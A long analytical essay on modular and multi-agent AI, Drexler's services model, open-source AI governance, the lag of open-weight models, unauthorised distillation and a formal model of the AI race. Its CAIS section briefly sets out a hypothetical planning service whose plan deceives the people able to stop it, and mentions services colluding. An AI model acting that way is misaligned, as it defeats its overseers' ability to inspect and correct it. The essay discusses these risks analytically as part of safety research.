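The first large lump was *foundation models*, general-purpose base models that developers adapt to many tasks. Neither Drexler nor Hanson had emphasised them. The 2023 essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report missed them, and illustrates their effect with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks would cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate the most profitable ones first. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, all ten would cost $1.009 trillion. In the second case, very little automation happens until someone pays for the general model, and then it can spread quickly.

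The essay still expected specialisation, because large general models cost more to run than small specialised ones. Translation might need only a small model, while a company might want its AI chief executive to be as general as possible.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one unified system. One reader commented that this was too much credit. The reader argued that copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had the same memories and largely the same values, had no internal factions, and had not been assembled from modules. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had described, and did not plot or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals. The author agreed that GPT-4 was not very modular, but added that human assistants also have general abilities and people still divide their labour.

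In 2023 Drexler reviewed his predictions and acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single kind of model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the services model still fitted, because developers used fine-tuning and prompts to give general models particular jobs. But he conceded that language models had weakened his argument that a unitary general system would be much harder to build, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected. By 2025 he had incorporated the change into his theory. In the subtitle of an essay in *AI Prospects*, he writes that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he says that systems with several components have become dominant, and treats this as support for his view.

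Giving copies of a model different roles may provide some modularity, but a role is much weaker than a module. When an operator tells one copy to write a plan and another to criticise it, both keep all the abilities and blind spots of the original. Drexler was largely right that companies would sell AI as services and divide work among several calls to a model. But his safety argument also relied on components that lacked certain skills and on independent critics. The remaining controls are outside the model: which data it receives, which tools it can use, how long it may run, and who reads the record of what it did.

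### How safe parts make an unsafe whole

Even with real modules and strict limits, checking each part is not enough. Small errors add up over a long chain. If a job has 20 steps that each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, the whole job succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). Better components would fix that, but they would not fix a mismatch between components that already work perfectly.

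A company might use two AI services to free up disk space. The first scans the computers each night and lists large files. Under its specification, it may list a file only if no program has it open. The second deletes the files on the list and must never delete anything else. Testers check thousands of files and find no errors in either service.

On the twentieth of the month the first service lists a payroll file. No program has it open, because the payroll program runs only on the last day of the month. The second service deletes it, and ten days later the company can't pay its staff.

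Both services met their specifications. The first service's designers used the list to mean "files not in use at the time of the scan", but the second's assumed it meant "files nobody needs". The interface specified the list's format but not its meaning. Both services had bounded tasks and fixed weights, so those features of Drexler's design did not prevent the loss. Testing the two services together would have caught the problem only if the test covered the end of a month. A safer interface would require approval from each file's owner, or a waiting period before deletion.

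A harmful plan can pass through an interface in the same way. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined a bounded service that writes plans for curing cancer. The service finishes on time and has no goals of its own, but its plan might involve deceiving people who could stop it, or even causing human extinction. Shah agreed the dangerous subgoals could reappear in the plan. He suspected they would be easier to find and correct there than inside an agent, though he said he couldn't really explain why. People can inspect a plan before anyone acts on it, but Dai was imagining a developer who had removed that check to save time.

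People can also cause such failures deliberately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that someone can combine models to do harm even when each is safe by itself.

Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that stable components could combine into systems with unexpected behaviour, and that linked services might begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it. Services might also collude, which he thought designers could prevent by keeping the services diverse and limiting communication between them. He still considered these problems easier than controlling a self-modifying agent that might be working against its operators. That seems right for a failure like the payroll file, which engineers can trace and repair, but it is less reassuring when a combination of components does serious damage the first time it fails.

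### What teams of agents have shown

Developers now build many *multi-agent systems*, in which several language-model agents split a job and message one another. These systems are the closest thing to a practical test of Drexler's design, but the test is imperfect because the agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure by closely analysing 150 records of such teams at work. The researchers then used a language model to apply these categories to more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. The failures fell into three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

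In one case, a supervising agent repeatedly tried to log in to a service with the wrong kind of username. Another agent had information about the required format but did not share it, and the supervisor never asked. In another case, a team wrote a chess program and checked that it compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. Stronger models might have avoided some of these mistakes, but in both cases, as in the payroll example, information was missing at the point where one agent's work connected with another's.

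The study was not designed as a controlled comparison, so it does not show that single agents would have done better. Kim and colleagues ran such a comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested a single agent and four ways of organising a team on four sets of tasks, using model families from three developers, in 180 configurations. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and comparable budgets of text to process, so a team could not do better just by doing more work.

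The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can split into parallel parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. This fits Ngo's objection well. Dividing work helps when the parts are nearly independent and hurts when each part needs the full context of the others.

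Kim and colleagues also estimated that, compared with a single agent, agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. A coordinator that checks work before passing it on therefore seems to contain many errors, though not enough to match a single agent on this measure. The study used 2025 models, and teams of better models may compare more or less favorably with a single agent.

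Budgets matter because teams of agents in commercial use often consume far more computing power than single agents. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a team led by its Claude Opus 4 model beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal research test. It also said its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens. Nobody outside the company has checked the test.

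All these comparisons measure success at tasks, which is only part of control. A team of agents could score lower than a single agent and still be easier to stop or correct. Cemri and colleagues could trace failures to particular exchanges because the systems kept records of the agents' plain-language messages. This is some evidence for Drexler's claim that people can oversee opaque components by watching what passes between them. The evidence would be stronger if someone had tested whether overseers catch more dangerous actions in a team than in a single agent with equally good records.

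### Modular systems without shared parts

A system can be modular even if its developer shares none of its parts. A company that writes every module itself can still test them separately, restrict what each may access, record what passes between them and replace one that fails. Conversely, thousands of developers can build on the same base model even though nobody can separate it into modules.

Arguments about modular AI don't automatically apply to a shared pool of modules, or vice versa. If someone finds a flaw in a safety filter that many companies use, a company with a modular system can replace the filter. The number of other companies that have to do the same depends on how widely they shared it.

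## Why do rivals contribute to common libraries, and who controls them?

A company that builds its software from modules can choose which ones to publish. Publishing a module lets competitors use the work for free, yet Meta, Google and OpenAI released PyTorch, JAX and Triton, and their rivals train models with them. Companies do this partly because a component improves faster when more people work on it. They also earn money from other products that the shared components support.

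### What a module is worth

In *Design Rules, Volume 1* (2000), the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark credited the computer industry's rapid innovation to modular design. Engineers could experiment with one part of a computer as long as they followed the *design rules*, the decisions that applied to every part. Baldwin and Clark used the theory of financial options to value this freedom. An option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to do something. Similarly, a team that redesigns a part can keep the old version if it dislikes the new one.

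Suppose a team redesigns a whole system. Let X be the value of the new design minus the value of the old one. Nobody knows X in advance, but assume that it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (or spread) of σ. Half of all redesigns then turn out worse than the original. The team discards those and loses only the cost of trying, so before that cost one attempt is worth on average

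E[max(X, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

Now suppose the system consists of j independent modules of equal importance. The variances of independent parts add up, so if the whole system still has variance σ², each module has variance σ²/j and a spread of σ/√j. The team can keep the modules that improved and reject the others. Redesigning all of them is therefore worth

j × 0.40σ/√j = 0.40σ√j.

With 16 modules, the value is 1.60σ, four times that of redesigning the system as a single block, because the team no longer has to accept a bad part to get a good one.

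The formula leaves out the costs of experimenting on each module and creating the modular architecture, both of which Clark and Baldwin (2002) subtract in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*. A module's value also depends on its "visibility", meaning how far changing it forces changes elsewhere. In PyTorch, the format for storing tables of numbers is highly visible because almost everything else uses it, while a tool that loads images from a disk is much less visible.

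Suppose σ is $10 million and each attempt costs $500,000 to build and test, whatever the module's size. After that cost, one attempt on the whole system is worth about $3.5 million, and one attempt on each of 16 modules is worth about $8 million in total. Dividing the system into 16 modules therefore pays only if designing the interfaces costs less than $4.5 million. With 64 modules, building and testing cost $32 million, which cancels the entire gain.

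Pooling work adds value in a similar way. If two developers redesign the same component independently and share the results, each can use the better version, or keep the old one if both attempts fail. This is worth about 0.68σ to each, compared with 0.40σ for working alone, and each still pays for only one attempt. The second attempt adds less than the first because it helps only when it produces the better design. It adds even less if both developers read the same papers and try similar ideas.

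This kind of calculation requires that people can rank the results afterwards, one of the conditions listed in Baldwin and Clark's follow-up, *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*. Engineers can time two GPU kernels and pick the faster, but they may not be able to tell which of two safety filters will stop more unexpected attacks. Pooling attempts is worth less when nobody can reliably choose between them. The calculation also fits the software around a neural network better than the network itself, because nobody can swap the network's learned contents piece by piece.

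### When contributing pays

A *free rider* uses a shared component without helping to build it. In a model of this problem, Baldwin and Clark found that developers have more reason to join an open-source project, and to stay, if its code is more modular or has more option value (*The Architecture of Participation*, 2006). Free riding also falls, because modular code gives developers separate pieces of work to exchange.

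Contributing to a common library can be profitable without any generosity or agreement between rivals, as long as the contributor's own benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose two companies each need one tool that loads training data and another that saves a model's progress. Each tool is worth $500,000 to each company and costs $300,000 to write. A company that writes both gains $400,000, even if the other company copies them and contributes nothing.

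Because the two tools are separate, the second company can take the data loader once the first has published it, and gain another $200,000 by writing the other tool. If the tools were one inseparable program, the second company would have nothing left to write. If each company writes one tool and they exchange them, both gain $700,000. Either would do even better by waiting for its rival to write both, but it would have to manage without them in the meantime.

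Publishing code also takes work, because someone must document it and answer questions. Suppose this costs $20,000 per tool. Once each company has written one tool for itself, it saves $20,000 by keeping the tool private, whatever its rival does. But if both keep their tools private, each has to write the second tool too, and gains $400,000 instead of the $680,000 from both publishing. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

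Companies that expect to keep exchanging code have a reason to share their changes. Private changes also take work to maintain, because engineers must refit them whenever the shared library changes. If a company publishes its changes, the library's maintainers, who have the authority to change and release it, can do much of that work.

Modularity doesn't always help, because a company can also take the one module it wants and ignore the rest of the project. Some jobs attract no volunteers. If a security review costs $700,000 and is worth $500,000 to each of the two companies, neither will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $300,000. A foundation that collects membership fees can pay for such work.

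### What companies share and what they keep

In these examples, free riders do not harm the contributor. But a rival may use the free tool to win the contributor's customers, so companies have to weigh what they save by sharing against the business they might lose.

The risk is small if the shared component is a *complement* to what the company sells, meaning that demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI, and free models give people more reason to buy them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Nvidia says it has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gave up no important product when it released PyTorch.

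Sharing also spreads maintenance costs across many companies and makes hiring easier, because a new engineer who has used PyTorch at university needs less training. A company whose engineers maintain a popular library can ensure that it works well with its own products, and learns about changes early.

Such interests can also shape public arguments about openness. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell signed a letter in July 2026 opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories argued that such models encourage competition and make it harder for one supplier to lock in its customers. They may be right, but several of them also sell the computers or cloud services that people would use to run the models.

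Companies don't share the parts that customers choose them for. If a laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of running its model, its rivals can halve their costs too, and competition may force them all to pass most of the saving on to customers. OpenAI could release Triton without giving away the weights of its flagship models, its private training data or its training methods. A tool can also stop being worth keeping private. Once several rivals have built an equivalent, a private version brings little advantage but still costs money to maintain.

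### Who can change, close or charge

A component that is free to use now may not stay free. Users' protection depends largely on whether they could *fork* it, which means continuing an independent copy. An open-source licence generally lets anyone fork the code already released, even if the owner puts later versions under stricter terms.

The legal right to fork an open-source project is useful only to those who can afford to develop the fork. *Is Open Source a Closed Network?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports critics' complaints that Amazon Web Services improperly copied the open-source search engine Elasticsearch into its own service. In 2021 the company behind Elasticsearch moved new versions to more restrictive licences. Amazon forked the last open version as OpenSearch and paid engineers to develop it, which most of Elasticsearch's users could not have done.

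AI developers depend on components with very different owners:

| Component | Who can change it | Who can close it or charge for it | Could users fork it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Its maintainers, many of whom work for large companies | Nobody, for versions already released | Yes, but keeping up with new chips would take a large team |
| Model Context Protocol | Its maintainers | Nobody, for the published protocol, though the owner of a tool can charge for using it | Yes, but a fork is useful only if others adopt it |
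| Hugging Face | The company, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | The company, for the site and its services | They could copy its open libraries and many models, but not its community |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | OpenAI | OpenAI, within its contracts | No, because they never receive the weights |

### PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol

In September 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board. These companies compete in chips or cloud services, and each had reason to worry about investing in a library that a single rival controlled.

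The PyTorch Foundation's board handles money and membership, while maintainers decide what goes into the code. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so a company can't buy a vote on a technical change by paying a larger fee. It can still gain influence by employing people who do much of the work, and Meta's engineers remained central to the project after it moved to the foundation. The foundation makes it harder for Meta to take PyTorch away from others, but it doesn't give every user an equal say.

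The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also began inside one company, Anthropic, which published it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. Ten applications that each use the same 50 tools may need 500 separate connectors. If they share a protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 60 implementations. Anthropic benefits because its model Claude is more useful when it can work with more tools. OpenAI adopted its rival's protocol in March 2025.

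In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed an agent called goose. The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, but MCP's existing maintainers kept control of its technical direction.

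Forking MCP would take far less work than forking PyTorch, since MCP is mostly a written specification. But a company can use its own version of PyTorch alone, while a private version of MCP can't communicate with tools that support only the original. A fork of MCP would probably succeed only if several large developers switched to it together. The same companies could also weaken the foundation without breaking any rule by adding private extensions that work best with their own products.

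### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is harder to replace because it is a running service as well as a collection of files. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In its announcement, Nvidia said the platform had more than 18 million users and three million models. It promised that Hugging Face would remain open to everyone and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. The idea apparently came from Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue. Tom's Hardware reports that he approached Nvidia while considering what his company should do next.

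Nvidia could keep this promise and still favour its own products. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that some social media commenters worry Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its chips. Rival chip designers also use Hugging Face to test their hardware and reach developers, and may be less willing to rely on it once a competitor owns it.

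Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face neutral. The investor Michael Monaghan told Axios that neutrality would keep developers on the platform (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). But Nvidia's chip business is worth far more than Hugging Face, so a small gain in chip sales could make up for losing some of the platform's users. The commercial incentive to stay neutral is therefore a weaker safeguard under Nvidia than it was when Hugging Face had no chips to sell.

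Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December 2026, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two unnamed people who said the US Department of Justice had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Such inquiries often end without a lawsuit.

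The pledge also depends on who runs Nvidia, whereas a foundation's rules would depend less on one executive. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported concern that his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to ITPro's *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as CEO*.

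If Nvidia broke its promise, users could move the open libraries and many of the models to another site, as far as the licences allow. They would have to pay for storage and downloads, and persuade millions of people to publish there. Large companies could keep private copies of what they need, but smaller developers would lose much of the benefit of a site that nearly everyone uses.

### OpenAI and Cursor

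Customers have much less protection when they rent access to a model. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

OpenAI had a contractual right to cancel its contract with Cursor within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore had reason to worry that a customer would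 become a better-equipped rival, though it was also in a long personal and legal feud with Musk.

The threatened cutoff would have done limited damage. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (International Business Times, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Users could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and connected it to Cursor. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warned that a personal account could not replace several of Cursor's most convenient features, because they rely on models supplied through Cursor.

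When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended access instead of cutting it off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement puts stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and outputs. The companies have not published the financial terms or explained the protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, but nobody has confirmed it.

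The two companies resolved their dispute, but developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor did not know for three months whether they would keep them, and they had no part in the negotiations. Owners also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice before retiring these models from its standard service, and that customers' fine-tuned versions would stop working on the same day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens, up from $2, though a cheaper new model may be good enough for simple jobs.

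Cursor had more control over one of its own models. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot can't switch off a copy that Cursor has already downloaded, but political pressure may make the copy harder to use. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out open-weight models made in China.

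### When standards preserve old designs

Even a component that nobody can close may hold developers back. Baldwin and Clark's calculation values changes within modules, but a better design may require different modules. Clark and Rebecca Henderson had studied this problem earlier in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), using makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Established manufacturers repeatedly lost their lead when new machines combined familiar components in new ways. Engineers at one of them, Kasper Instruments, dismissed a successful Canon machine as a copy of their own, recognising the parts but missing how differently they worked together.

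Shared AI software could have the same effect. PyTorch and the GPU kernels beneath it are very fast at the operations that transformers need. A researcher whose new architecture depends on a different operation may have to write fast code for it before anyone can compare the architecture fairly with a transformer. Without that code, a good idea can look too slow to pursue. Common interfaces can also reduce performance. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) describes a view among product designers that modular structures are better when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. Performance may matter more at the largest AI laboratories, where a small gain in efficiency can save a lot of money.

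The history of AI frameworks suggests that developers can abandon an early standard if the replacement is good enough. Google's TensorFlow was the leading framework in the late 2010s, but most researchers had moved to PyTorch within a few years. They could switch one project at a time, because one laboratory can train a model in PyTorch while others still use TensorFlow. Leaving a protocol like MCP would be harder, since applications and tools would have to change together or support both the old and new protocols for years.

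## Does sharing make the race more dangerous?

When developers share a component, those who are behind usually gain more from it than the leader. The leader then has less time for safety work before a rival catches up. Faster catch-up also makes it harder for one company to dominate. How much this matters depends on how fast useful components spread and what a leader would do with a longer lead.

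### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch used the index to find the latest date on which no model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months.

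The test sets a low bar for open models. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as matching an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that leading companies do not always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting services that run open models badly.

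The lag also depends on the skill and the country. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, using a different index and the newer GLM-5.3.

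A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. AISI found that in April 2026, only two months before GLM-5.2 came out, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had recorded. Even if the lag in months stays constant, the gap in ability grows whenever the leaders speed up.

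OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, though OpenAI and Google have released weaker ones. On Epoch's index in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, with overlapping margins of error. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Open weights can't explain why the top three are so close, and if everyone stopped releasing weights, none of the three would gain a long lead over the other two.

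### Algorithms spread more easily than computing power

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published many of its methods, and two of them became widely used. *Multi-head latent attention* (MLA) compresses the record that a transformer keeps of the text so far, so the model needs less memory to answer. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) trains a model to reason by having it write several answers to each problem and making those that score above the group's average more likely. This removes the need for a second network to predict the scores. In February 2025 DeepSeek also released much of the code it uses to train and serve models efficiently, including fast kernels for MLA.

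Moonshot built Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on a design close to that of DeepSeek's V3 model, including multi-head latent attention (MLA). Open training libraries added DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A company that adopts such designs avoids paying for the failed experiments behind them, but it still has to train its own model.

Developers can sometimes reproduce an advance without its details being published, since just knowing that an approach works saves them a lot of effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months,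 some with several times less training compute.

The estimates in Epoch's index show how large such savings can be. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it calls the second figure speculative. If both are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the compute. By January, however, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7.

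Sharing makes it cheaper for a follower to imitate the leader, but does not put the follower ahead, because the leader can use the same algorithms on more machines. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If a published method halves everyone's computing needs, the tenfold gap remains. Even a follower that learns a new method on the day of its release needs perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader keeps working. Some methods, including the transformer, save proportionally more computing in larger training runs, so sharing them may favour the company with more computers.

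Epoch concludes that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though it admits that its evidence is limited. So far, it seems that shared algorithms keep followers within several months of the leaders, and greater computing power helps the leaders stay ahead.

### Distillation without permission

A follower can also train on the outputs of a rival's finished model. Most leading closed developers forbid this, but they struggle to stop it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model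 within 24 hours.

OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to a US House committee. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) noted that DeepSeek had not publicly answered them. US agencies including the National Security Agency made such accusations against six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, and on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

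Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses and through data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. These records would be strong evidence that the campaigns took place, but the company did not publish them. Its claim that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed. Anthropic also uses the claim to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would restrict some of its competitors.

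Epoch's rough guess is that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can cut the computing a follower needs severalfold. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 for R1 itself, but a version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9. About four billion tokens of output can be enough to distil R1, and Epoch thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a company that wants a strong reasoning model probably still needs its own large-scale training by trial and error, and it can't distil a model that its rival keeps private.

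Anthropic also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original model. A follower could add its own safeguards, but may not bother if it is cutting costs to catch up. Anthropic gave no test results for the models it accused others of making this way.

Critics see a double standard. Klaassen (2026) writes in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington calls it fair use when US laboratories train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on US outputs. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* makes a similar complaint. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models. Whoever is right, this copying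 narrows the gap in ability between rivals and reduces their trust in each other.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows why that combination could be dangerous. It models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

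A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth that much to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower therefore stays behind if

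s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

In the paper's model, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap between the leader and its rival. With e = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If sharing narrows the gap to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 percent. The leader's attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but the smaller gap limits how much safety it can maintain.

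Sharing can also affect the risk by changing the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to build trust. If the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.2 but enmity also falls from 1 to 0.4, the risk stays at 50 percent. Distillation without permission seems likely to raise enmity instead. If it reduces the gap from 0.3 to 0.2 and the resulting quarrel raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.25 and the risk rises from 40 to 75 percent.

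These percentages are illustrative. Nobody knows how to convert a four-month lag into a value of Δ, or how much safety a laboratory gives up to finish a month sooner.

### What free safety would change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all safety precautions slow developers down. Some precautions might instead come from shared tools that everyone can use without losing speed. Their paper does not cover this case, but its reasoning extends to it.

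Suppose such tools give every team a safety level of f without slowing it down, and only safety above f slows a team. The leader can now always choose f + Δ. This slows it by no more than its lead, so the follower can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution that slows it down. The leader can go higher only while the follower would rather lose than take the risk, which holds up to the old limit of Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore the larger of f + Δ and Δ/e, again capped at 1.

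| Gap Δ | Enmity e | Free safety f | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |

Between bitter rivals, a gain of 0.3 in free safety exactly offsets a loss of 0.3 in the lead. A package of shared components therefore leaves the world worse off if it narrows the gap by more than it adds in free safety, even if every safety tool in it works.

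In the last row, the tools don't reduce the risk at all. The leader could already reach 0.5 without them because the follower was not desperate to win, so the leader uses the free tools to save effort. Free safety tools help most when rivals are hostile and close together in the race, but those rivals may also be the least willing to cooperate on building them.

### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything. At present, several companies sell similar models, and a company that releases three months late can still find customers. Losing is therefore less damaging, which has the same effect as lower enmity and lets the leader be more careful. The pressure to take risks could return if AI systems began to do most AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. Epoch notes that the leading companies can already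 run more of the best models on their own research than their competitors can.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about capabilities. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, their formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster for two teams that know each other's capabilities, and 50 percent for two teams that know neither their own nor each other's. With five teams, the figures are 83 and 80 percent, so ignorance still reduces the danger, but by much less. However, adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win.

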